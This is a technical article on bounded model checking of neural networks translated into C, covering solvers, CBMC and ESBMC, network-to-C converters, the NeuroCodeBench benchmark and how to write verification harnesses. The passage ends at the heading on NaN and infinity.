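# Bounded model checking of neural networks written as C programs

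## Neural networks, safety properties and verification tools

Bounded model checking of neural network code analyses the C program that computes a trained neural network, either to find errors or to prove that the network has none of a stated kind. An engineer writes the network in C, adds a condition that its outputs must meet, and runs a tool that translates the program and the condition into one logical formula. A solver then searches for an input that breaks the condition. If it finds one, the engineer has a failing case to examine. If it proves that none exists, the condition holds for every permitted input, usually far more inputs than anyone could test one by one.

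The method combines two lines of work that developed separately. Software engineers have long used automatic tools to look for bugs in C code. Machine learning researchers built tools that analyze a network as a mathematical function, without modeling the program that computes it. But a car or a medical device runs that program, with its rounding and memory accesses. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out that type conversion errors in conventional software have destroyed a $370 million rocket in flight, and they want guarantees for neural networks at the same level of detail.

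### Neurons, layers and networks

A neuron is a small function from several numbers to one. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the products together, and adds a constant, the bias:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b

The neuron then applies an activation function to u to produce its output. The most common choice in verification work is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Other networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), or the hyperbolic tangent. The activation function must be nonlinear, because otherwise any stack of neurons would reduce to a single weighted sum.

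A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same inputs. In a feedforward network, the outputs of each layer become the inputs of the next, with no path leading back, so the network is a chain of functions applied in order. Training sets the weights and biases, which are constants by the time verification starts.

Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons with zero bias, and an output that adds the two neurons together:

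f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

For the input (0.749, 0.498) the first neuron gives 0.004 and the second 2.741, so the output is 2.745. For (0.7, 0.5) the first weighted sum is −0.1, the ReLU turns it into 0, and the output is 2.7. Image classifiers work the same way with many more neurons. They have one output per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest output.

### Safety properties and robustness

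In ordinary software a programmer can say what each part of the code should do. Nobody can do that for the individual weights of a trained network, so properties of networks usually mention only inputs and outputs. The standard form is

x ∈ H ⟹ f(x) ∈ G

or in words: every input in region H gives an output in region G. For the small network, H might be all inputs with x₁ between 0.7 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.5, and G all outputs of at least 2.4. A counterexample is an input inside H whose output falls outside G. One is enough to refute the property.

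Robustness is the best-known case. Take one input c, say a photograph that the network classifies correctly, and a small distance ε. The network is robust at c if every input within distance ε of c gets the same class:

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⟹ arg max f(x) = arg max f(c)

Here arg max gives the class with the highest score, and ‖x − c‖ is the distance between the two inputs. Under the maximum norm, each pixel may change independently by up to ε, so H is a box. Under the Euclidean norm, H is a ball. Verification researchers like the box because a list of simple inequalities describes it exactly. The output condition also reduces to inequalities, which require the correct class to score at least as high as every other class.

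Robustness is a local property, so a proof for one photograph does not carry over to another. The proof also does not show that the network classified the original photograph correctly.

### Solvers and model checking

A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether any assignment of values makes it true. If so, the formula is satisfiable and the solver returns the assignment. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers, arrays or other objects, each with a background theory that defines how they behave. The choice of theory can change the answer. For example, the formula x + 1 < x has no solution in the integers, but if x is a signed 32-bit vector whose addition wraps around, it has exactly one, x = 2,147,483,647, because adding 1 to the largest value produces the smallest.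 To prove a safety property, a tool gives the solver the property's negation, "x is in H and f(x) is not in G". A satisfying assignment is a counterexample, and if the formula is unsatisfiable, the property holds.

Model checking is similarly exhaustive, but it applies to systems that change over time. The checker treats the system as a machine with a finite set of states and rules for moving between them, and checks whether any possible run violates a specification. Large systems have too many states to visit individually, so bounded model checking limits the search to runs of at most k steps and encodes them all as one formula. In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999), Biere, Cimatti and colleagues illustrate this with a three-bit register that should shift in a zero at each step until it is empty, but that shifts in a one because of a deliberate error. The formula contains three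 copies of the register, one for each state in a two-step run. It requires that no copy is empty and that the last leads back to an earlier one, so that the run can continue forever. The formula is satisfiable because a register full of ones stays full of ones, which violates the specification that the register eventually becomes empty.

For a C program, the state consists of the values of its variables, and the bound usually limits how many times each loop repeats. The classic bounded model checker for C is CBMC, the C Bounded Model Checker. In *The C Bounded Model Checker*, Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023) run it on a function that computes the absolute value of an integer by negating it when it is negative. With overflow checks switched on, CBMC reports a failure and prints the input that causes it, −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer.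 If a bounded model checker finds no violation, the result holds only within the bound, unless the tool also shows that no loop can run longer.

### Two families of tool

Anyone who wants to check a network can therefore turn to either of two kinds of software.

Software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC take programs in a general language like C and have no special handling for neural networks. They process a neuron as a loop of multiplications and additions followed by a comparison. They model the machine's arithmetic and can check for errors that have no counterpart in the mathematical function, such as reading past the end of an array of weights. They also have requirements that a purely mathematical tool avoids. Manino and colleagues list a model of how the program uses memory and assumptions about external libraries, including the one that supplies functions like the exponential.

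Dedicated neural network verifiers, such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN, take the network itself as input and normally treat it as a function on real numbers. Because they accept only neural networks, they can exploit the network's structure, as the small network above can illustrate. Suppose we want to prove f ≥ 2.4 on the box with x₁ from 0.7 to 0.8 and x₂ from 0.4 to 0.5.

Bound propagation starts from the input ranges and computes the range of each neuron, layer by layer. The first weighted sum, 2x₁ − 3x₂, lies between −0.1 and 0.4, so after the ReLU it lies between 0 and 0.4. The second, x₁ + 4x₂, lies between 2.3 and 2.8, and the ReLU does not change it. Adding the ranges puts the output between 2.3 and 3.2. These bounds are correct but too loose to determine whether f ≥ 2.4. The output would reach the lower bound only if both neurons reached their minimum at the same input, but the first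 does so at x₂ = 0.5 and the second at x₂ = 0.4.

Case splitting removes the slack. If the first sum is zero or more, its ReLU leaves it unchanged and the output simplifies to 3x₁ + x₂, which is at least 2.5 on the box. If the sum is negative, its ReLU outputs zero and the network's output is x₁ + 4x₂. A negative sum also means that 3x₂ is greater than 2x₁, and hence greater than 1.4, so x₂ exceeds 0.466 and the output exceeds 2.56. The output is above 2.4 in both cases, so the property holds. Each case is a linear program, because it minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and efficient algorithms exist for solving linear programs.

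Each ReLU whose input has an uncertain sign can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ. For the most popular architectures and properties, the exact decision problem is NP-complete. Many techniques in dedicated tools therefore aim to avoid case splits. Bound propagation had already shown that the second neuron's sum stays positive, so that neuron needed no split. Reluplex, an SMT-based solver that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, postpones splits until the search requires them. Other tools encode each ReLU with a variable restricted to 0 or 1 and call a mixed-integer optimiser. The most effective current tools use branch and bound, which quickly computes linear bounds, splits wherever they are inconclusive, and repeats.

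*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Bound propagation on its own is sound but incomplete, as the failed attempt at 2.4 shows. Soundness also depends on what the property describes, and a dedicated verifier usually proves properties of the real-valued function f.

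### Rounding, and why the order of a sum matters

Most neural network code approximates real numbers with the 32-bit IEEE 754 floating-point format, called single precision, which is the C type float on nearly all machines. It stores a number as a sign, an 8-bit exponent and a 23-bit significand. A leading 1 is implied rather than stored, which gives 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The next number above 1 is about 1.00000012, and 0.1 has no exact representation. After every addition or multiplication, the machine rounds the result to a number the format can hold. Double precision works the same way with 64 bits and 53 significant binary digits.

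Each rounding error is tiny, but it breaks a rule that school arithmetic takes for granted. In double precision, the numbers available just above 2⁵³ are the even integers only. The exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two of them, and the default rounding rule sends it back down to 2⁵³. Adding another 1 has the same fate. So

(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) = 2⁵³ + 2.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the grouping of the terms can change the result. In single precision, this already happens at 2²⁴ (16,777,216). The choice of format can also change the result. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

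A neuron's weighted sum is this kind of calculation, often with hundreds of terms. Parallel hardware may add the terms in whatever order is fastest, and that order can differ between devices or even between runs. One set of trained weights therefore defines a single function on real numbers, where the order is irrelevant, but many slightly different functions on floating-point numbers. The differences are usually confined to the last digits, but they matter when an output lies close to the edge of G, for instance when two classes have almost the same score. C source code at least specifies one order of operations and one number format, so a software verifier has a definite calculation to analyse.

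### From circuits to neural networks

Bounded model checking began with hardware. The checkers of the 1990s represented sets of states with binary decision diagrams, a data structure that often outgrew the computer's memory. Biere and colleagues replaced the diagrams with calls to a SAT solver, and found that this used much less space and quickly produced counterexamples of minimal length. In 2004 Clarke, Kroening and Lerda's *A Tool for Checking ANSI-C Programs* presented CBMC, which applied the idea to C. CBMC was still partly intended for hardware. Companies wrote a C prototype of a circuit before designing the circuit itself, and CBMC could check that the two agreed. At that stage it treated float and double as fixed-point numbers, so it did not yet reproduce the rounding described above. The hardware and software versions shared the 2018 award of CAV, the main conference on computer-aided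 verification, according to *Bounded Model Checking*, a web page at Johannes Kepler University Linz.

Work on neural networks started separately. In *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers*, Pulina and Tacchella (2011) encoded safety questions about multilayer perceptrons (plain feedforward networks) as combinations of linear constraints and ran the best SMT solvers of the day on them. The formulas were too hard for the solvers to be of much practical use. Reluplex and its successors later made progress by building support for the ReLU activation function into the solver.

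The two lines of work met in 2019, when Sena, Bessa and colleagues, in *Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA*, extended ESBMC, a bounded model checker built on SMT solvers, to networks written for Nvidia graphics processors. They reported 28 adversarial cases, which are inputs close to a known image that the network misclassifies. The scale was modest, with illustrations showing the vowels A and O on a grid of five by five pixels. A 2020 follow-up, *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks*, made part of the checking about ten times faster by inferring facts about the program's variables in advance. The 2021 work by Sena and colleagues covered fixed-point and floating-point code, and networks with hundreds of neurons.

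The field still lacked a common set of test problems with known answers. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) supplied one, with 32 networks in plain C and 607 safety properties. It joined the 2024 edition of SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, so tools written for device drivers and similar programs now had to handle neural networks as well. A second version, with 912 problems, followed in the 2026 edition.

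## Translating a trained network into C

Engineers usually train a network in a Python framework such as PyTorch or Keras, then save it as a file that holds the weights and a description of the layers. A software verifier cannot read this file, so engineers translate the network into a C program that computes the same function. They use a converter for all but the smallest networks.

### What a converter produces

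NeuroCodeBench 2.0 translates networks into C with keras2c and onnx2c, which were both built to run networks rather than to verify them. *Keras2c* (Conlin, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) describes a converter for the control computers of DIII-D, a fusion experiment in San Diego where neural networks predict how the plasma will behave. One network there took 48 milliseconds per prediction in Python, with swings of up to 12.5 milliseconds, while the C version took 1.7 milliseconds and varied by about 0.02. onnx2c targets microcontrollers, which have little memory. Both settings need simple, predictable code, which also suits a bounded model checker.

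keras2c extracts the weights from a trained Keras model and writes them into a C source file. It puts the layers in an order in which each one runs after the layers that supply its inputs, and generates a function that calls them one by one. The layers themselves come from a library of about 1,500 lines, with one C function per layer type.

onnx2c starts from ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format to which PyTorch, TensorFlow and other frameworks can export. According to the project description on ecosyste.ms, it generates a single C file in which a function called `entry` runs the whole network. The weights are constant arrays, and the file reserves its buffers at compile time, so the program never requests memory while it runs.

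In this style, the network with two ReLU neurons from the previous section looks roughly like this:

```c
#include <math.h>

static const float W[2][2] = {{2.0f, -3.0f}, {1.0f, 4.0f}};
static const float b[2]    = {0.0f, 0.0f};

void dense_relu(const float x[2], float y[2]) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {         /* one pass per neuron */
        float u = b[i];
        for (int j = 0; j < 2; j++)       /* weighted sum */
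            u += W[i][j] * x[j];
        y[i] = fmaxf(u, 0.0f);            /* ReLU */
    }
}

float network(const float x[2]) {
    float h[2];
    dense_relu(x, h);
    return h[0] + h[1];
}
```

Each loop runs exactly twice, whatever the input. A verifier can therefore replace it with two copies of its body without missing any behavior, so the usual caveat that a bounded result holds only up to the bound does not apply. The program has no recursion or dynamic memory. The input affects only the arithmetic and the comparison inside `fmaxf`, not which array elements the program reads. A dense layer with a thousand neurons uses the same few lines with larger constants, so only the amount of arithmetic grows.

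For large models, keras2c can save the weights in separate files, which the program loads into dynamically allocated memory when it starts. A verifier given only the source code then has no access to the weight values.

Newer generators mostly keep to the same restrictions. emmtrix's *New Open-Source Release* presents an ONNX-to-C compiler whose output uses no dynamic memory and has fully static control flow. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) extends a generator of certifiable C code for aircraft to multi-core processors. Parallel code is faster but harder to verify, because a tool must also consider how the cores' steps can interleave.

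### One network, many C programs

An ONNX file describes a network as a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplication. The standard defines what each operator computes, but not the order of the additions inside a matrix multiplication, which affects floating-point results. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) therefore argues that nobody can verify the behaviour of a floating-point network without knowing the order of all its operations. Whoever writes a converter has to choose that order. emmtrix's *ONNX Community Meetup 2026* (2026) lists evaluation order among the practical problems of building an ONNX-to-C compiler.

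The code above starts each sum with the bias and then adds the products. Suppose the bias is 1 and both products are 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. Adding the first product to 1 gives a value halfway between 1 and the next single-precision number, which rounds back to 1. The second product is lost in the same way, so the sum is 1. A converter could also add the products first and the bias last. The products then add up to 2⁻²³, and adding the bias gives 1 + 2⁻²³, which single precision represents exactly. An assertion that this neuron's output exceeds 1 fails in the first program and holds in the second, although both faithfully translate the same ONNX file.

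The same operation can also be coded in different ways. A two-dimensional convolution, the basic operation of many image networks, slides a small grid of weights across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. keras2c does this with nested loops. TensorFlow copies the input into one very large matrix and multiplies that, which takes more memory but is faster on big inputs. *A C Code Generator for Fast Inference and Simple Deployment* (2020) describes a third style, which writes out every multiplication, addition and maximum with the weights as literal numbers. The first neuron above would become a single line, `h0 = fmaxf(2.0f*x0 - 3.0f*x1, 0.0f)`. The verifier then has no loop to unwind and no weight array to model, but the file grows with every operation.

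In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) sort these decisions into four levels, with aircraft certification in mind. Level 0 is the formula on real numbers. Level 1 adds the number format and the treatment of overflow. Level 2 fixes the order of every scalar operation and the approximation used for functions such as the exponential. Level 3 covers the compiler and the hardware, including the rounding mode. A C program fixes most of the level 2 details. The main exception is the approximation of mathematical functions, because a call to `expf` does not specify how the library computes the exponential.

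### Preparing a file for the competition

A converted network must still be made into a verification task. The rules of SV-COMP, the software verification competition, require each task to be a single C file that does not rely on undefined behaviour or a particular machine's conventions. Manino and colleagues keep the parts of a task separate in their repository because many properties share one network. These parts are the network, the numerical libraries, the declarations of the competition's special functions, and a harness. The harness is a small main function that supplies arbitrary inputs, calls the network and checks the property.

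The build tool CMake first merges these parts into one file. In one task, the merged file holds a network with 21 inputs and 2 outputs, whose first weight array has 168 rows of 21 numbers. The team then runs GCC's preprocessor, which pastes in the contents of the standard headers and so makes the assumptions about the host machine explicit. The headers also bring in function attributes, which are compiler-specific annotations outside the C standard. The team finds these with a second compiler, Clang, and removes them. Finally, the team checks the finished file by compiling it with GCC, using dummy versions of the competition's special functions so that linking succeeds.

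Recompiling catches edits that break the file, but not a change in what the program computes. It does not rule out undefined behaviour either, and Manino and colleagues note that checking for this requires manual inspection.

### Which networks the converters cover

keras2c handles dense, convolutional, pooling, recurrent and batch normalisation layers, among others. The PyPI's *keras2c* page for version 2.0, from December 2025, still lists transposed and depthwise convolutions as work to do, and its list of supported layers does not include attention, the central operation of today's language models. onnx2c implements 91 of 166 ONNX operators at least partly.

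Such gaps affect what researchers test. Hopfield networks, a recurrent design that can repair corrupted input patterns, traditionally use a step function as their activation, but Manino and colleagues replaced it with smoother functions to stay compatible with keras2c.

*QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) adds a common front end to these steps that accepts networks in ONNX, Keras, TensorFlow and NNet format, as well as C code. It generally supports the same layer types as keras2c, but NNet can describe only fully connected feedforward networks. The tool converts the network to C, and the user adds the property to the C code. If the target device uses fixed-point arithmetic, the code needs some rewriting before ESBMC checks it.

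Sena and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their method extends to any feedforward, convolutional, recurrent or graph neural network that consists of ordinary neurons. The complete networks in the NeuroCodeBench 2.0 benchmark are only fully connected, recurrent or residual (a residual network adds a layer's input back to its output), and the only convolution is a small one-dimensional layer that is a separate task. keras2c generated the C code for the Hopfield networks and for a group of networks that approximate a polynomial, and onnx2c generated the code for the other four groups.

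### Checking graphics-processor code instead

The 2019 study by Sena and colleagues analysed code for Nvidia's CUDA platform rather than plain C. A CUDA network does most of its arithmetic through two libraries, cuBLAS for matrix operations and cuDNN for activation functions and other neural network operations. The team wrote simplified source code for the library functions, tested it against the originals, and gave it to the verifier in their place. Their matrix multiplication is a triple loop that adds the products one at a time, so here too the verifier analysed one chosen order of operations.

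The vowel-recognition network had 14 neurons in three layers, with sigmoid activations. In the main experiment, the tool started from a vowel the network recognized and searched for a misclassified image within a given Euclidean distance. The 14 searches took 1 to 63 hours each, about 19 on average. The team confirmed the adversarial images in MATLAB. They attributed the long running times to bit-precise reasoning. They also noted that DLV, a tool based on real arithmetic, had found adversarial cases for 12-layer networks in 20 minutes or less.

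A second experiment measured how thoroughly a set of images exercises the network, using four criteria that compare the neurons' responses to pairs of images. The measurement took about 20 minutes on the 200 training images, and coverage fell short of the target of 80% of neurons under every criterion. The verifier had far less to search because every input was a fixed image.

The adversarial searches ran with the checks for invalid pointers, array bounds and division by zero switched off, so they provide no evidence about memory errors, one of the main reasons to analyse code. Sena and colleagues also warn that their lookup table for the sigmoid could in principle produce false adversarial cases, that a network trained on so little data is probably easy to fool, and that changing the number of layers takes considerable work. The group moved to C in its 2021 papers.

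### Testing the translation

Manino and colleagues tested part of their translation against known answers. They took 333 tasks from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for dedicated neural network verifiers, and converted the networks with onnx2c. The dedicated tools had found counterexamples for 208 of these tasks. When the team ran the C programs on those inputs, the violation reappeared in 206 tasks. The other two tasks concerned a ground robot and a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard example in control theory. None of the five known counterexamples for the robot or the six for the oscillator reproduced the violation in C, and the team dropped both tasks.

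A badly wrong translation, such as one with two weight matrices swapped, would probably have made many more counterexamples fail, so the test is good evidence against large translation errors in these networks. It is less sensitive to small errors, because an input that breaks a property by a wide margin still breaks it if the outputs shift slightly. The two failures do not show that the C programs are safe, since some other input may violate the property. Rounding may have caused the failures by moving an output back across the limit, but a converter fault or a mistake by the original verifier would have produced the same result.

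The remaining 125 tasks are labelled "safe". They had no input to rerun, because a proof of safety doesn't produce one. Manino and colleagues say they have to trust the verdicts of the real-valued tools for these tasks.

### How far to trust the converter

A software verifier proves a property of the C file, so it matters whether the device runs that file. The DIII-D control system runs the code that keras2c generated. If an engineer verified that code, a converter fault could not invalidate the proof, because a wrong weight would either leave the property true or lead to a counterexample. The fault could still harm anything the property does not cover, such as accuracy. If the device instead runs the network through other software and the C version exists only for the verifier, the engineer must trust that the converter preserved the network's behaviour.

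Much of the evidence on converter faults concerns an earlier step, the export from a framework to ONNX. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 resolved bug reports for the PyTorch and TensorFlow exporters. The conversion crashed in 56% of cases. It produced a valid file that described the wrong model in another 33%, which is more dangerous for verification because nothing stops the engineer from continuing. About three quarters of the faults arose where the exporter replaces each operation with its ONNX equivalent.

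Jajal and colleagues also converted models and compared their outputs before and after conversion. The outputs differed for 20 of 1,605 real models (1%) and 320 of 3,544 randomly generated ones (9%). Some of these differences may be ordinary rounding, because the tolerance was 10⁻⁷, which is less than the gap between 1 and the next larger single-precision number. The tests may also have missed some faults, because the real models were run only on inputs that their owners had supplied.

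Software that optimises a network heavily has more places where faults can occur. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports 56 new bugs in two such systems, TVM and ONNX Runtime, after two weeks of automated testing. Developers had confirmed 42 of them, and 33 of those were in optimisations. This is a reason to prefer plain generators, though none of these studies examined onnx2c or keras2c.

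The most recent results are more reassuring about careful 32-bit conversion. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted five public models with four widely used tools and compared every predicted class with PyTorch's. All 34 strict 32-bit conversions agreed with PyTorch on every input, out of 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences. The scores behind the predictions shifted by up to 0.0045. This changed no predictions on ordinary data, but a verifier searches for the worst permitted input, where the scores of two classes may be closer than that. In four conversions of image models to 8-bit integers, between 2.4% and 4.1% of the predictions changed even though overall accuracy stayed the same. Rane also found five converter defects. All of them caused an error message, but two did so only when the finished model was loaded.

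Converters include their own tests. By default, keras2c generates ten random inputs and compares the C program's outputs with those of Keras. The emmtrix compiler compares its C code with ONNX Runtime and measures the difference in units of the last binary digit. Rane's results suggest that classifiers are better tested on inputs for which the original model's top two classes have nearly equal scores. A set of 200 such inputs exposed all 46 conversions that had changed at least 0.5% of predictions. With 200 random inputs, the detection rate was 95% for image models and 67% for text models.

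## Stating safety properties as assumptions and assertions

A converter produces a C file that computes the output for one input at a time. To turn this file into a verification task, an engineer adds a harness that covers every input in the region H at once and specifies the condition G that the outputs must meet. The harness uses a few special functions that the verifier interprets itself.

A nondeterministic input function returns an arbitrary value of its type. In files for the SV-COMP competition, the function for floats is `__VERIFIER_nondet_float()`, and ESBMC also accepts `nondet_float()`. An `assume` statement then restricts the inputs by stopping any run in which its condition is false, and the stopped run counts as correct. An `assert` statement raises an error if its condition is false when execution reaches it. SV-COMP's reachability category, which includes the NeuroCodeBench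 tasks, expresses assertions with a function called `reach_error`, and the property is that no run of the program calls it.

The verifier looks for a run that satisfies every `assume` and then violates an `assert`. The `assume` conditions describe H and the `assert` conditions describe G, so the inputs of such a run are a counterexample.

### A harness for robustness

The function `dense_relu` from the previous section computes two numbers, ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂). Suppose they are the scores of class 0 and class 1. At the input (0.75, 0.45) the scores are 0.15 and 2.55, so the network predicts class 1. This harness checks that the prediction stays the same when each input changes by up to 0.05:

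```c
extern float __VERIFIER_nondet_float(void);
extern void  __VERIFIER_assume(_Bool);
extern void  reach_error(void);

void dense_relu(const float x[2], float y[2]);  /* the network */

int main(void) {
    const float lo[2] = {0.7f, 0.4f};
    const float hi[2] = {0.8f, 0.5f};
    float x[2], y[2];

    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
        x[i] = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();       /* any float */
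        __VERIFIER_assume(x[i] >= lo[i] && x[i] <= hi[i]);
    }                                           /* now x is in H */
    dense_relu(x, y);
    if (!(y[1] > y[0]))                         /* y is outside G */
        reach_error();
    return 0;
}
```

The box contains about 5.6 trillion pairs of single-precision numbers, and the harness covers all of them. The property holds by a wide margin. In the first section, bound propagation on the same box gave at most 0.4 for class 0 and at least 2.3 for class 1, apart from rounding. Because the inequality is strict, a tie counts as a failure.

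An `assume` affects only the statements after it, so placing one below the assertion would not restrict the runs that the assertion checks. Making an assumption about the outputs is worse, because `__VERIFIER_assume(y[1] > y[0])` just before the check would discard every failing run and the harness would always pass.

Some example programs leave out the input function and declare `float x;` without giving it a value. Many verifiers treat such a variable as arbitrary, but the C standard does not guarantee any particular behavior when a program reads it. SV-COMP therefore requires the input function.

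### Translating a VNN-LIB property

Dedicated neural network verifiers usually read properties in VNN-LIB, a text format based on the input language of SMT solvers. Without its variable declarations, the robustness property above looks like this:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.7))
(assert (<= X_0 0.8))
(assert (>= X_1 0.4))
(assert (<= X_1 0.5))
(assert (>= Y_0 Y_1))
```

Here X stands for inputs and Y for outputs. A VNN-LIB file states the negation of the property, so each `assert` is a condition that a counterexample must satisfy, unlike an `assert` in C. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that, for robustness, the file must describe an input for which any one of the other classes wins. With more than two classes, the last line is therefore a list of alternatives joined by `or`.

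To translate the file, an engineer turns the input conditions into `assume` statements and negates the output condition inside an assertion:

```c
__VERIFIER_assert(!(y[0] >= y[1]));
```

Without the negation, the assertion would require class 0 to win. An example task from NeuroCodeBench 2.0, printed by Manino and colleagues, also negates a condition. Its network encodes a logical formula with 21 variables, which is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the first output equal 1 and the second equal 0. The assertion is therefore `!(t2[0][0] >= 1.0f && t2[0][1] <= 0.0f)`, and a "safe" verdict means that the formula has no solution.

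Decimal bounds need care because most have no exact binary representation. The constant `0.7f` is slightly less than 0.7, so the assumption in the harness admits one extra value just outside the intended box. This can produce a counterexample on the edge but cannot hide one. An assertion with a rounded bound can miss a violation. Since `2.3f` is slightly less than 2.3, the check `y >= 2.3f` accepts an output just below the limit. Sena and colleagues warn about such constants in both fixed-point and floating-point code. The shift can be much larger in fixed-point code with few fractional bits.

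Dedicated tools also have trouble at the boundary. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the stated conditions within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because one tool could prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed one, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026 the organizers began requiring the input to satisfy its conditions exactly. A tool still earns points if the output meets the counterexample's conditions only within 10⁻⁴, but that counterexample does not count as evidence against a tool that reported a proof.

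### Properties beyond input and output bounds

The condition inside `assume` or `assert` can be any Boolean C expression. For example, H can be a ball instead of a box if the harness sums the squared distances from the centre and compares the total with ε². Sena and colleagues note that verification tends to be faster with boxes.

A harness can also fix only some of the inputs. In NeuroCodeBench, a Hopfield network with 64 inputs should restore a pattern of ones. Its harness leaves 31 inputs free between −1 and 1 and sets the other 33 to 1, so that a majority is always correct. For networks trained to imitate a polynomial, the harness computes a straight-line approximation of it and asserts that the network's output stays within a given distance of that approximation. Manino and colleagues wrote six versions of this assertion for each network, doubling the permitted distance each time, and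 chose the distances so that three hold and three fail.

Some properties compare two runs of the same code. A function is monotone if a larger input never gives a smaller output, which no bound on a single output can express. In C, the harness calls the function twice:

```c
float a = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
float b = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
__VERIFIER_assume(isfinite(a) && isfinite(b) && a <= b);
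__VERIFIER_assert(f(a) <= f(b));
```

Monotonicity still has the form "inputs in H imply outputs in G" if the pair (a, b) counts as one input and the two results as one output. The formula is larger because the verifier has to analyse two copies of the function. The check matters because the SoftSign activation function, x/(1 + |x|), is monotone on the real numbers but not in single precision.

NeuroCodeBench 2.0 applies the same idea to other relations that should hold between results:

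- Symmetry, such as cos(x) = cos(−x).
- Periodicity, which compares the sine or cosine at two points 2π apart.
- Inverses, such as log(exp(x)) = x.
- Finite differences, which compare nearby outputs to check the slope of a function.

The benchmark includes 58 properties of mathematical functions. Some are true in mathematics but false in C because of rounding. The team tested each property on every possible 32-bit input and found that 42 hold.

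A harness can also call two networks, such as the original and a compressed version, and assert that they choose the same class. An assertion inside the network code can check a condition on a hidden neuron's value.

VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express most of this directly because it assumed one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the workaround of merging several copies of a network into one ONNX file before verification. The tool then checked a different file from the one in use, and it could not reuse results from one copy when checking the others.

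Version 2.0, announced in December 2025 (Daggitt, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*), removes much of this gap. A file can now declare several networks, refer to hidden values and state each variable's number type. It can also declare that two networks are the same, or that they share a structure but have different weights. Roy and colleagues expect large efficiency gains from this, because a solver can reuse bounds from one copy in the other. Every benchmark in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version in the new format. C is still more general, because a harness can include ordinary program code, such as the steps that scale a sensor reading before the network receives it.

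### Specifications that fail silently

If no input satisfies the assumptions, every run stops before it reaches the assertion. The property is then vacuously true, and the verifier correctly reports "safe" whatever the network computes.

A small typing error is enough. Suppose an input should lie between 0.05 and 0.06, and the engineer writes the lower limit as `5.0f` when it should be `5.0e-2f`. The assumption becomes

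```c
__VERIFIER_assume(x >= 5.0f && x <= 0.06f);
```

and no number satisfies it. Version 1.0 of NeuroCodeBench contained two files with this kind of mistake, both for a lunar-lander controller. Manino and colleagues report that an exponent was missing from the constant bounds, which left the assumption empty. One file carried the label "unsafe", so a verifier that analysed it correctly would have received a penalty for answering "safe". The other carried the label "safe", which was right for the wrong reason, and a correct verdict there revealed nothing about the network.

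An engineer can test whether any input satisfies the assumptions by temporarily replacing the final check with an unconditional call to `reach_error()`. The verifier should then return "unsafe" and print an input. If it returns "safe", no input satisfies the assumptions. A useful second test is to run the network on a known example, such as the centre of the box, and check that the example satisfies the assumptions. This test can also catch a region that is in the wrong place but not empty.

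The same unconditional call can appear by accident. Manino and colleagues print a harness for the ReLU function that should report an error if a non-positive input gives anything but zero. Its last lines have this form:

```c
if (y != 0.0f);      /* the semicolon ends the if statement */
    reach_error();   /* so this call always happens */
```

In C, a lone semicolon is an empty statement. Here the semicolon after the condition is the whole body of the `if`, so the indented line below runs regardless of `y`. As written, the program is unsafe even though the ReLU is correct. Deleting the semicolon fixes this. The error is in an illustration, and the benchmark files may not contain it. Clang warns about an empty `if` body by default, and GCC does so with `-Wextra`.

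This mistake is easier to notice than an empty assumption because it produces a counterexample. The engineer can run the program on the reported input and see that the output is correct. Engineers usually notice a reversed inequality in an assertion the same way. NeuroCodeBench 1.0 had two files with this error, one for the logistic function and one for the hyperbolic tangent, both labeled "safe". Each required a result to be at least some value when it should have been at most that value.

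Five more files passed an integer to `isgreaterequal`, a comparison macro that expects floating-point arguments. Another file had a sound specification but the wrong expected verdict. The output of a Hopfield network approached 1 but did not reach it for all inputs, so the team changed the label from "safe" to "unsafe". Overall, 10 of the 607 tasks needed correction, although specialists had written them and many had known answers. SV-COMP participants found nine of the errors while preparing for the 2024 competition, and Manino and colleagues found the Hopfield error.

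### NaN and infinity

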